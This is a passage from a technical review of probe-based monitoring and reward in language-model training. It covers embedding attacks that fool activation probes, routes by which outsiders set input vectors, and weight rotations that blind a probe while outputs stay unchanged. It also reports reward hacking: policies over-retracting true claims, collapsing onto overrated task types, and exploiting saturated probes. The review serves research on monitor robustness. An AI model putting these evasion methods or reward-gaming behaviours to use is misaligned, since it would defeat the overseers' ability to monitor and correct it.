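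Some of these successes are less complete than they look, because they are commonly scored with teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that a vector with 99.96% accuracy under teacher forcing reproduced only 40% of the text on average when Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output. In other runs, the figure was close to 1%. The few errors under teacher forcing fell mostly on the first two tokens, and an error there made the rest of the output wrong. When they required perfect reproduction, a single vector still made the model reproduce 1,438 tokens on average.

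This is far more than Fort's law predicts. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per vector and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so with χ = 20 and 16 bits per entry the law gives about 190 tokens. Most of the discrepancy comes from the choice of text. The targets were passages from books, which a language model can partly predict without the vector, so the vector does not have to supply the full 17 bits needed to specify each token from the vocabulary. Tarasov and colleagues also report the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total uncertainty about the passage. For Llama it was 4,391 bits, or about 3 per token.

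Dividing the number of bits in one vector by the information gain gives a figure comparable to χ. The table lists this figure for the paper's four main models, assuming 16 bits per vector entry. The last column uses the paper's results from a better search procedure.

| Model | Bits in one vector | Tokens reproduced | Information gain (bits) | Input bits per bit gained | Same, better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
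| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 | 1,438 | 4,391 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 430 | 1,639 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 32,768 | 335 | 1,208 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40,960 | 214 | 783 | 52.3 | 19.1 |

The value for Pythia-1.4B falls in the middle of Fort's range, although it comes from a different experiment. But the values in the last two rows depend heavily on the search procedure, so a measured χ describes the best attack found so far. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025), the conference version of Fort's paper, describes the laws as upper bounds on susceptibility, but a bound based on a measured χ can fail if someone improves the search.

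χ also depends on the model's depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, repaired each cut with a little training, and measured the capacity again. The model reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32. The vector size and vocabulary stayed the same, so χ in Fort's formula would have to account for the whole fifteenfold difference.

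Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turned the counting argument into a proof. Suppose that no entry of an input vector is larger than r in size and that the model cannot tell apart entries closer together than ε. Then a vectors with d entries each give at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(da) distinguishable inputs. A model that always writes its most probable next token has one continuation for each input, whereas there are V^t possible texts of t tokens. Some texts must therefore be out of reach once

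t > a · d log₂(1 + 2r/ε) / log₂ V,

and beyond that length the reachable share shrinks exponentially. This is Fort's law with χ = 1 and with log₂(1 + 2r/ε) in the place of p. Meyer and colleagues note the resemblance between their measurements and Fort's, though they did not work out the connection.

Their measurements on Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models support a linear law. With one to five vectors in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly, for book passages and for random tokens, and success dropped sharply past the threshold. The measured slopes were between 8 and 20 times below the simplest version of the bound and between 5 and 11 times below the tightest. (The abstract's "factor less than 10" is slightly too generous.)

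Meyer and colleagues also argue that the linear growth must end, because a model of finite precision has a limit that no number of vectors can overcome. But the threshold in their proof grows exponentially with d, so it is beyond the length of any text a model could process. They support the argument with experiments in which models fine-tuned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens fail abruptly on longer ones, but this might equally be a limit on what the models learned from short examples. The linear law is the relevant one for an attacker with a few vectors.

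### From dictating text to changing a probe's score

All of these experiments controlled the model's output text, and none tried to change a probe's score. By a simple count, a probe would be a much easier target, because a monitor's decision to flag or not is only one bit. At Fort's rates for Pythia, controlling one bit of output takes 15 to 25 of the 8,192 bits in the example vector, or about 0.3% at most. But those rates apply to text at the end of the network. A probe often reads a middle layer, where χ may have a different value because it depends so strongly on depth.

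An attack on a monitor also has to leave the attacker with a useful answer. The counting argument gives a rough upper limit on the input bits this takes. Fixing an arbitrary 200-token answer word for word takes at most 200 × 15.6 = 3,120 output bits, which at χ = 20 requires 62,400 input bits, or about eight vectors. If the model would have given the answer anyway, little information has to come from the vectors, and the attacker will usually accept any wording with the same content. Preserving behaviour could therefore take anywhere from almost no input bits to this upper limit.

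A vector optimised for one purpose can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues optimised a vector to make the model reproduce the opening of a benchmark question, then placed it before the same opening in ordinary text and had the model choose among four continuations. On the HellaSwag benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where chance is 25%. On exam questions that required a written answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place barely reduced it. Blocking the model's attention to the optimised vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer reproduce the text.

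This experiment does not show that embedding attacks always ruin the model's answers, because the vectors were optimized to reproduce a text, with no reward for keeping the model's other abilities. A test of a probe under this kind of attack therefore needs to include answer quality in the attacker's objective. Otherwise, the probe may fail only on inputs that also make the model useless, and the developer will learn little about attacks that fool the probe and still get useful answers.

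The number of conditions the attacker must satisfy also depends on how the probe pools its scores. Averaging gives one condition, while taking the maximum over *N* tokens gives *N*. An attacker who controls *a* embedding vectors of dimension *d* can adjust *a* × *d* numbers. With *d* = 512, two vectors give 1,024 adjustable numbers against 500 conditions for a 500-token text, so the attacker may have enough freedom even under maximum pooling. But this count doesn't guarantee success, because the conditions may conflict and each vector affects the other positions indirectly, through the model's layers.

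The position of a controlled vector sets a firmer limit on the attack. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector cannot change the activations of the tokens before it. Fort's attacker controlled the beginning of the input and could influence everything after it. An attacker who controls a vector at the end of a message could not lower the scores that a harmful request produced earlier in the message.

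The closest available evidence on whether an attacker can satisfy many internal conditions at once comes from another experiment by Tarasov and colleagues. They penalised the vector when it made activations in the first four or eight layers point in different directions from those of the same text without the vector. If this constraint left the vector little freedom, the vector should have held much less text. The amount it could hold fell by 28% in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 335 to 243 tokens, by 8% in Pythia-1.4B and by 5% in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 1,438 to 1,795 tokens, which also suggests that the original search had missed better solutions. The penalty only pushed activations towards normal, and a probe could still detect a small remaining difference, but the results suggest that requiring normal-looking activations would still leave the attacker some freedom.

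Vectors that reproduce the same text equally well can be far apart and nearly at right angles to each other, so an attacker who also has to satisfy a probe has many vectors to choose from. The region of vectors that reproduce a text accurately shrinks as the text gets longer, which leaves the attacker less choice. Researchers with white-box access have defeated activation probes.

### Who can set the vectors

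People who run an open model themselves can set its input vectors, but they usually have no reason to attack a probe, because they can also switch it off. Their access is mainly useful for testing and for preparing attacks on somebody else's copy. Developers can also use embedding attacks to look for weaknesses before deployment.

Systems that somebody else runs but that accept something other than text are more worrying. Fort names some retrieval systems and models that take images, where outside data enters as vectors without passing through the tokeniser. In a typical image model, an encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the word embeddings. The user controls the picture, and pixel values are nearly continuous. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 8 bits per colour value, has about 1.2 million bits, compared with about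 3,100 for a text message of 200 tokens.

The user is still limited to vectors that the encoder produces for some picture. Finding a suitable picture with gradients also requires access to the encoder and the language model, or to close enough copies. Image input therefore gives the user more control than typing but less than setting embeddings. It is also a problem for a probe trained only on text, because the training data contains no activations from image positions.

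Many retrieval systems paste relevant passages into the prompt, so an attacker who plants a document can still supply only text. Other systems compress documents into vectors. Tarasov and colleagues mention AutoCompressors, which summarise earlier parts of a text as vectors, and the In-Context Autoencoder, which does something similar with a separately adapted encoder. If the operator runs the encoder, an outsider is still limited to text, but a system that accepts vectors prepared by others gives the outsider the access that Fort assumed.

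Customised models could give customers the same access. Developers can adapt a model without changing its weights by learning a few input vectors, called soft prompts, that they place in front of every request. A hosting service that accepted soft prompts from its customers would let them set embeddings. Prefix tuning inserts learned vectors at every layer. In Tarasov and colleagues' tests on the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 16 layers, these vectors could reproduce about ten times as much text as soft prompts could. The customer also sets 16 times as many numbers, so the increase is roughly in line with Fort's counting argument. "Access to embeddings" is therefore too loose a description of what a service allows, since a customer with access to every layer controls many more numbers.

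### Gradients for an attacker who can only change tokens

Gradients help even an attacker who cannot set embeddings directly. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes the quantity the attacker wants to raise by approximately g · (e′ − e), where g is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the embedding. One gradient computation therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, whereas an attacker without gradients would have to run the model once for each candidate. The estimate is reliable only for small changes in the embedding, and swapping tokens often changes it a lot.

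*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by comparing gradient-guided token replacements with random ones at the same positions in Wikipedia passages. The aim was to raise the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token. GPT-2's loss on unaltered text was 3.92. When the attack could change up to 30% of the tokens, random replacements raised the loss to 8.52 and guided ones to 11.03. At a limit of 5%, the figures were 4.81 and 5.38. The guided attack raised the loss more at both limits in all six models tested, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5.

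Some of the difference in loss may be an artefact, because the attack's objective appears to score the altered text, including the replacements. The attack can therefore succeed partly by inserting tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The effect on the model's subsequent output is a better measure. Chan and colleagues measured it as the edit distance between the outputs for the original and altered text, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-2, the distance was 0.25 with guided replacements and 0.18 with random ones at the 5% limit, and 0.64 and 0.57 at the 30% limit. Gradients helped by this measure too, but the advantage was smaller.

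When the attack used the gradient to estimate each replacement's effect and tried only the top one at each position, GPT-2's loss reached 8.91, hardly more than with random replacements. Most of the advantage came from using the gradient to list candidates and then running the model on each one, which eventually raised the loss to 11.65. An attacker who can compute gradients and test candidates on the model is considerably stronger than one who can only compute gradients.

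That attacker could be someone who uses a downloaded model to prepare text for a hosted copy. If the hosted model or its probe differs from the attacker's copy, the gradients and the checks become less reliable. Chan and colleagues did not test that case. They also did not attack a probe, although guided replacements changed GPT-2's activations more than random ones did. They did not require the altered text to keep its meaning, and the replacements with the highest estimated effect will often change it.

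## Policies rewarded by a probe on a frozen copy

A policy trained on a frozen-copy reward is in much the same position as an attacker with only text access, because it can change its score only by changing its text. But it has advantages over the prompted testers in Blandfort and Graham's experiments, because it gets a graded score rather than a verdict and makes far more attempts. In the main study of this arrangement, Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 steps with 32,768 rewarded texts per step, or about 11.8 million in all. They all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and gains from a positive result, so the study's controls matter as much as its headline figure.

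### From a false claim to a reward

Checking whether a sentence about a court case is true usually takes a web search, and reinforcement learning needs millions of such verdicts, which is expensive. The researchers therefore paid for one set of verdicts and trained probes to imitate them. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT answer about 21,000 questions from LongFact++, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the checkable claims, about 65 per answer and 5 million in total, and looked each one up twice. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

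Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The untrained model kept 39% of its false claims, and only 15% of its corrections removed the error without adding a new one.

Four probes trained on these data work in sequence while the policy trains. The policy writes an answer, and the frozen copy processes it. The first probe, itself a small transformer, marks which tokens belong to the same claim. The second uses the activations across each claim to estimate the probability that the claim is false. If this probability reaches 0.7, the policy gets a new prompt about the claim and writes 32 alternative repairs, which the frozen copy also processes. One of the remaining probes grades corrections and the other grades retractions, and training compares each resulting reward with the average of its group.

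The reward depends on both the probe's estimate and the frozen Gemma's judgments of the repairs, which are obtained through ordinary prompts. An unreadable repair receives −0.2. The reward is 0 if the repair is vague or mentions the fact-checking exercise, or if the policy stands by the claim. Otherwise, the reward is the probe's estimate, clipped to between 0.1 and 0.95.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65. They also subtracted an amount λ from the probe's estimate and adjusted it at every step:

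λ_new = λ + γ(r − 0.4),

where r is the current share of retractions and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows for as long as retractions exceed 40% of the total. The course of training suggests that they needed it. After 60 steps, the policy correctly retracted 50% of the false claims that the monitor caught, up from 13%, while the share it fixed had slipped from 4% to 3%. Training had begun with the cheapest kind of text that the reward would pay for. By step 360, the policy fixed 17% and retracted 36%.

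Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. One web search by Gemini per rewarded text would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Prasad and colleagues give a lower figure for the rewards on Goodfire's website, roughly $2,500 for the whole run. Neither the $3,818 nor the $2,500 includes the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search, those labels would cost about $58,000, which covers looking up 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading some 660,000 repairs. With the labels included, web search would cost closer to six times as much as the probes for a single run. The 90-fold difference applies to later runs that reuse the probes.

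### What makes up the 58%

The main result is a 58% reduction in false claims on 999 test questions. This figure is for the whole system, in which the monitor stays on and the policy picks the best of 32 repairs.

The original Gemma made 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained policy made 15.8 when nothing interrupted it. This 10% drop is the only part of the reduction that a user would get by running the trained weights alone.

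In the full system, the policy writes each repair into the answer and continues from there. These answers contained 9.6 false claims, which accounts for another 35 percentage points. Prasad and colleagues suggest that correcting an error early prevents later claims that would have built on it, and that it may also make the model more careful in general.

The repairs account for the last 13 points. Of the 9.6 false claims per answer, the monitor caught 5.4 and the policy retracted or corrected 3.1. But the monitor also flagged 0.9 true claims per answer, and the policy retracted or "corrected" nearly all of these. The net gain is 2.2 claims, which leaves 7.4 of the original 17.5.

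Much of this does not depend on training with the probes' rewards. The table compares the full system with simpler ones. All of them use the same monitor and write the repairs into the answer. The figures for the untrained model and for single repairs follow from the paper's detailed results.

| System | Overall reduction | Reduction from the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma, one repair per claim | 31% | – |
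| Gemma fine-tuned on the graded repairs | 39% | about 0% |
| Policy trained on probe rewards, one repair per claim | 57% | 10% |
| Policy trained on probe rewards, best of 32 | 58% | 10% |

With one repair per claim, training raises the reduction from 31% to 57%, so it accounts for a little under half of the total. The fine-tuned model used the same labels as the probes but no reinforcement learning, and its result comes from a single run.

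Several controls test whether the policy looked more truthful for simple reasons, such as making fewer claims or writing worse answers. Uninterrupted answers contained 63.4 checkable claims after training, compared with 63.6 before. In blind pairwise comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

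The choice of grader is a weaker point, because Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts. Its grading can catch text that fools the probe but is likely to miss text that fools Gemini itself. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which gives some protection against such errors.

More troublingly, training nearly eliminated Gemma's defense of true claims. Before training, it stood by 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, and afterward it stood by almost none. A frozen copy could not have prevented this, because the fault lies in the reward. Standing by a claim earned 0 whether or not the claim was true, and the two reward probes were trained only on repairs of false claims, with no examples of a true claim wrongly withdrawn. Giving way is usually right when at least 85% of the flags are right,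 and the 58% already subtracts the damage to true claims, but the same policy would do more harm with a less accurate monitor.

About 3% of answers failed more visibly. In one, about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy retracted its claim to know that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and withdrawing what it had just written.

### What freezing guarantees

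Write R(y) for the reward that the frozen copy and its probes give to a text y. The quantity that training raises, apart from the KL penalty, is the expected reward

Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y),

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy with weights θ writes y. The weights appear only in π_θ(y), so representation drift may still occur as a side effect of learning to write different texts, but it cannot earn anything by itself.

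The guarantee covers nothing on the text side. Split the reward into R = q + e, where q is what an accurate grader would give and e is the error. The first section gave the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty: its probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β). If β is large, so that training moves the policy only slightly, the average of any quantity f changes by approximately

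Cov(f, R) / β,

where Cov is the covariance over texts that the starting model writes. Taking f = R gives a rise in reward of Var(R)/β. Taking f = q gives a rise in true quality of (Var(q) + Cov(q, e))/β. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the genuine share of the improvement is

Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

With invented standard deviations of 0.2 for quality and 0.1 for the error, quality accounts for 0.04/0.05, or 80%, of the rise in reward. The other 20% comes from texts that the probe overrates. These shares apply only at the start of training. As the policy moves further, it writes texts that were rare or absent when the developers tested the probe, and the probe's errors on them may be much larger.

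The outcome of training depends heavily on the quality of the reward. In an abandoned experiment, the Goodfire researchers trained an earlier policy on Gemma's own written grades, and it ended up making more false claims than before. The policy could not have been evading a probe, because the experiment didn't use one. The researchers attribute the result to Gemma's difficulty in telling good repairs from bad ones. Gemma's activations contained better information than its written grades did. When untrained Gemma wrote 256 repairs for each flagged claim, choosing among them with the probes dealt with 34% of the false claims that the monitor caught, while choosing by Gemma's grades dealt with 22%.

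Prasad and colleagues also tested whether their probes still worked on the trained policy's own activations. They had the policy write 32 repairs per claim and used the probes to pick the best, with activations from either the policy or the frozen copy. The repairs chosen with the policy's activations fixed 22.9% of the caught errors and retracted 32.4%, compared with 22.7% and 32.7% for the frozen copy's. A developer could therefore discard the frozen copy after training to save memory. The monitor's recall on uninterrupted answers was 62% before training and fell by only about a point. When the answers included repairs, its recall was about six points lower for the trained policy than for the original model, though the remaining false claims may have been harder to catch.

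On Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues conclude that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment cannot support that comparison, because probes on a frozen copy do not reward the policy for changing its own representations. It does show that a fairly long training run did not spoil the probes by accident, but it provides little evidence about a policy that gains from spoiling them. In the paper, they acknowledge that further optimisation might let the policy evade even the frozen probes.

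The policy may also not have changed much. After training, its average KL divergence from the original model was below 0.02 per token on factual claims in ordinary answers. It presumably changed more on the repairs, where the reward applied.

### A probe for useful difficulty

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a reward that is hard to obtain for a different reason. Watts is also an author of the Goodfire paper. Language models learn little from tasks that they always or never solve, so it would help to train a second model, a generator, to write tasks of the right difficulty. Measuring difficulty requires running the solver several times on each new task, and a single attempt at a realistic software problem can take tens of minutes. In the paper's method, PROPEL, a probe predicts the solver's results from the activations of a frozen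 copy of the generator.

In the coding experiments, the generator, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote a short Python function, some inputs and a hint, and the solver had to reproduce the function's behaviour from examples. A task counted as useful if the solver succeeded in one, two or three of eight attempts. Tasks that failed an automatic validity check earned a fixed penalty, and valid ones earned the probe's raw score. Wolf and colleagues evaluated the trained generator by sampling new tasks from it and running the real solver on them, without using the probe's score. This is the right way to test a frozen-copy reward because it catches texts that the probe overrates.

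| Solver | Reward | Useful tasks | Valid tasks | Tasks on the commonest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None (untrained generator) | 10.1% | 66.5% | 31.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | One probe | 20.0% | 90.9% | 73.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | None (untrained generator) | 5.3% | 67.5% | 29.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | One probe | 12.6% | 88.3% | 67.4% |
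| 7 billion parameters | Lower score of two probes | 9.8% | 84.6% | 53.5% |

The share of useful tasks roughly doubled, although the probes were not very accurate. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on useful tasks and on other tasks) was 65% for the smaller solver and 62% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. The doubling is less surprising given the covariance formula, because any positive covariance between the reward and real usefulness is enough for some improvement at the start.

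Part of the gain comes from the validity check, which involves no probe. Among valid tasks alone, the useful share still rose, from about 15% to 22% with the smaller solver and from about 8% to 14% with the larger. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the probe and the frozen Qwen model but trained a different generator, Mistral-7B. A probe fitted to Qwen's activations could not be expected to read Mistral's, but the reward can still be computed because it depends only on the text Mistral writes. The useful share of all coding tasks rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. Almost all of that gain came from the validity check, because the share of tasks that were valid rose from 39.6% to 67.4%, while the useful share of valid tasks rose only from about 13% to 14%.

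The software experiment suggests the opposite. A 27-billion-parameter model planted bugs in real code repositories, and a bug counted as useful if the solver repaired it in one or two of three attempts. On repositories that neither the probe nor the generator had seen in training, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, while the share of valid bugs fell from 84% to 75%. The validity check therefore cannot explain the improvement, though the result comes from a single training run.

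Wolf and colleagues also trained a generator directly on the real solver's results. With the smaller solver, 14.0% of its tasks were useful, compared with 20.0% when the generator was trained with the probe. Direct training used 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 to label the probe's training data. One likely reason for the lower rate is that the solver's result is only a noisy yes or no, while the probe also ranks the tasks within each group.

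### The collapse onto sorting

With one probe and the smaller solver, nearly three quarters of the generated tasks were about sorting order. Whether this counts as semantic evasion is debatable. The reward did not favor variety, so the generator might have settled on one reliable topic even with a perfect probe. But four in five of the tasks were not useful, so the probe probably overrated the topic. An evaluation that used only the probe's score would have missed this.

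The first remedy was an ensemble of two probes, with the lower of their scores as the reward. A text then earns an undeserved reward only if both probes score it too high, so the ensemble helps only if the probes make different mistakes. With the larger solver, the share on the most common topic fell from 67% to 54%, but the gain in useful tasks shrank by 38%. With the smaller solver, the gain shrank by 27%, and the topic share fell only from 74% to 69%. The standard errors of those last two shares are 9 and 12 points, so there may have been no real reduction.

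In a small follow-up, the researchers collected valid tasks that the probe had rated highly but that proved too easy or too hard for the solver. They used these as negative examples for an additional probe. This kept most of the gain and avoided the collapse, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. Strengthening the KL penalty also reduced the collapse, but it lowered the share of useful tasks.

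### Checking the spread of rewards

A probe can classify a test set well and still give almost the same reward to everything the policy writes. Wolf and colleagues therefore measured the variance of the reward over 512 tasks from the untrained generator before starting reinforcement learning. This variance is the Var(R) in the approximation above, and it sets how fast the reward can rise for a given β.

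They report that the gains from training followed this variance more closely than they followed the probe's accuracy. Their four coding and mathematics probes are weak evidence for this. The variance was 0.116 and 0.145 for coding, and 0.008 and 0.033 for mathematics. Coding improved more in relative terms, since the useful share roughly doubled, compared with a 1.7-fold increase in mathematics. But mathematics improved more in percentage points, rising from 25% to 42% with the smaller solver and from 17% to 28% with the larger. The measured variance also includes the penalty for invalid tasks. A third of the untrained generator's coding tasks were invalid, compared with only 3% of its mathematics tasks, so some of the difference in variance may come from this penalty rather than from the probes.

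The variance also depends on scale. Multiplying a probe's scores by ten raises the variance a hundredfold and leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. Errors in the scores contribute to the variance just as real differences in quality do. The check can reject a probe whose rewards are nearly constant, but a high variance is not evidence that the probe is right.

### When the most accurate probe trained the worst policy

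Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar problem, and theirs appeared during training. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, each with a weight. In their set-up, a frozen language model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and a linear probe on the last token estimates the probability p_j that the answer meets criterion j. The reward is the weighted average

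Σ_j |w_j| p_j / Σ_j |w_j|,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j. The frozen model is not a copy of the policy here, since the policy is Qwen3-4B-Base and the judges are other models in the Qwen3 family. The guarantee is the same, because the reward still depends only on the text.

The researchers trained the policy on science questions with five different judges. GPT-4o, which had also labelled the probes' training data, scored the policy's answers to 100 reserved questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232. The table also gives the macro-F1 for each type of judge, which measures agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, where 1 is perfect.

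| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the judge that was most accurate on fixed answers produced the worst of the five policies, and training with the least accurate judge produced the second best. Each result comes from one training run, so the ranking is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe (0.573 to 0.708) and the written verdicts (0.523 to 0.662) overlap widely. The interval for the largest probe (0.432 to 0.575) barely overlaps that of the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, which produced the best policy, so that difference is harder to dismiss.

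Annotators from the research team, who did not know which model had written which answer, also preferred the policy rewarded by the best probe. They chose its answer on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained policy's answer on 6. Judging with the probe took a tenth of the time that written verdicts needed.

Xie and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong with the largest probe by examining its rewards at step 800, in eight groups of four answers. The rewards averaged 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group, so the probe was giving nearly full marks to every answer. For the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, the figures were 0.911 and 0.032. GPT-4o gave about half marks to the reserved-question answers from the policy trained with the largest probe. One of those answers scored 0 and contained repeated fragments of the label that introduces an assistant's reply. The policy was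 writing texts that the probe overrated, and representation drift cannot explain the gap because the probe read a frozen copy of the model.

Xie and colleagues, who used GRPO, suggest that such uniform rewards give the policy little to learn from. But the policy could end up learning from noise, which would be worse. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, compares the answers within a group and, in its standard form, divides the differences in their rewards by the group's standard deviation. A meaningless difference of 0.0005 in one group would then count as much as a real difference of 0.1 in another.

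The policy improved from 0.232 to 0.506 under this probe, so the rewards must have been higher for better answers than for worse ones at some stage. The saturation probably developed as the answers changed, in which case checking the reward's variance before training would have missed it.

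## Policies penalised by a probe on their own activations

When the probe is applied to the policy's own activations rather than a frozen copy's, the reward depends on the policy's weights in two ways. The weights determine which texts the policy writes and which activations it computes for each text.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Write R_θ(y) for the reward that a text y earns when the probe reads the activations of a policy with weights θ. The expected reward is

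J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R_θ(y),

and the product rule splits its gradient into two sums, Σ_y R_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) and Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇R_θ(y). Since ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), both sums are averages over the texts that the policy writes:

∇J = E[R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives the same two parts for any calculation that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps. The first average, called the text term here, makes well-rewarded texts more probable. The second, the activation term, changes the weights so that the same texts receive a higher reward. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes the second term as the direct influence of the weights on the cost.

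The activation term is zero when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, because the reward for a given text then doesn't depend on θ. When the probe reads the policy being trained, the term is generally not zero, but ordinary policy-gradient training treats each reward as a constant and omits it, so the update follows only part of the gradient of the expected reward. Putting the probe in the loss restores the activation term.

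A toy policy with two weights shows the difference. Weight a sets how often the policy cheats. Weight c lowers the probe's score on cheating answers without affecting what the policy writes. Suppose honest answers earn 0, cheating answers earn 1 − s with s = 0.9 − c, and the policy cheats half the time. The expected reward is then 0.5 × (0.1 + c), so a small increase in c raises the reward by half as much. This gain comes entirely from the activation term. Since c doesn't change the probability of any text, ∇log π is zero in the direction of c, and ordinary training never moves it, whereas training with the probe in the loss would raise it at every step.

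### Same texts, different activations

A large model's weights can be changed in millions of ways that alter a probe's reading but not the model's output. One such change uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The change multiplies every matrix that writes to the activation vector by Q, and builds the reverse operation, Qᵀ, into every matrix that reads from it. An activation h becomes Qh, each layer recovers QᵀQh = h, and the model writes every text with the same probability as before. The probe is not part of the model and does not apply Qᵀ, so its reading changes from w · h + b to w · Qh + b.

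In the first section's two-dimensional example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and a threshold of 2, the activation (3, 2) scored 12. A quarter turn takes it to (−2, 3), which scores −6 + 12 − 5 = 1. This is below the threshold, so the probe no longer flags the activation, although the model's output hasn't changed.

Normalisation layers limit which changes of basis are possible. Without them, any invertible matrix could replace Q, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Most language models rescale the activation before each layer reads it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its length (up to a constant). Rotating the activation before or after this step gives the same result because rotation preserves length, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains, but this is not true of stretches in general. For rotations to work, RMSNorm's learned scale factors must first be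 moved into the neighbouring matrices. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so arbitrary rotations no longer work. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite such models in RMSNorm form. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output stage must share the same rotation for the outputs to stay exactly the same.

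Even with these limits, activations with 4,096 entries allow about 8.4 million independent small rotations (4,096 × 4,095 / 2), and the text term is zero along all of them. Refitting the probe after a rotation would restore monitoring, because a probe with weights Qw would give exactly the old scores.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

The "forbidden technique" is training a model against the tools that people use to inspect it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of research on training with model internals, argues that because of the missing term, a penalty can make a text that triggers the probe less likely but doesn't teach the model to produce the same text with different activations. Any evasion should therefore come mainly through the texts, with changes in activations only as a side effect. The review credits the proof to *The Obfuscation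 Atlas*, a 2026 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. According to the review, the proof covers policy-gradient methods with scalar rewards, which include every method now in wide use for language models, but not all of reinforcement learning.

Critics reply that researchers invented reinforcement learning for problems without a usable gradient, and that it still finds whatever scores well. If a policy wrote an undetected dishonest answer once in 10,000 attempts, the 102,400 answers in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs would include about ten such answers. GRPO, the method used in those runs, would amplify each one strongly, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An answer that earns more than 15 equal others in a group of 16 gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9.

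Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists as an open question how hard it is to break a probe without gradients. One commenter expected a model to learn fairly quickly to avoid triggering the probe, and thought that reinforcement learning might even be worse than training through the probe, because the evasion might carry over to other probes.

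*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, supports such training for a design modelled on the brain but not for language models. In the brain-like design, rewards update a system's desires but not the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads, so, he writes, "the loop doesn't close". Language models have no such separation, and he thinks the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for them. In a later footnote, he concedes that his own design has a weakness too. The reward will reinforce a deceptive plan that happens to avoid the alarm, and partial successes could lead to such a plan step by step.

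The critics' sampling argument shows how a policy can find texts that the probe misjudges, but it doesn't show why activations would change on a fixed text. Whether they do depends on how an update made for one text affects the activations on another. Let the reward include a penalty of λ times the probe's score, and let η be the learning rate. To first order, one update along the text term changes the score on a fixed text y by its inner product with ∇s_θ(y), and the penalty's share of that change is

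−ηλ Cov(s_θ(y′), ∇s_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y′)),

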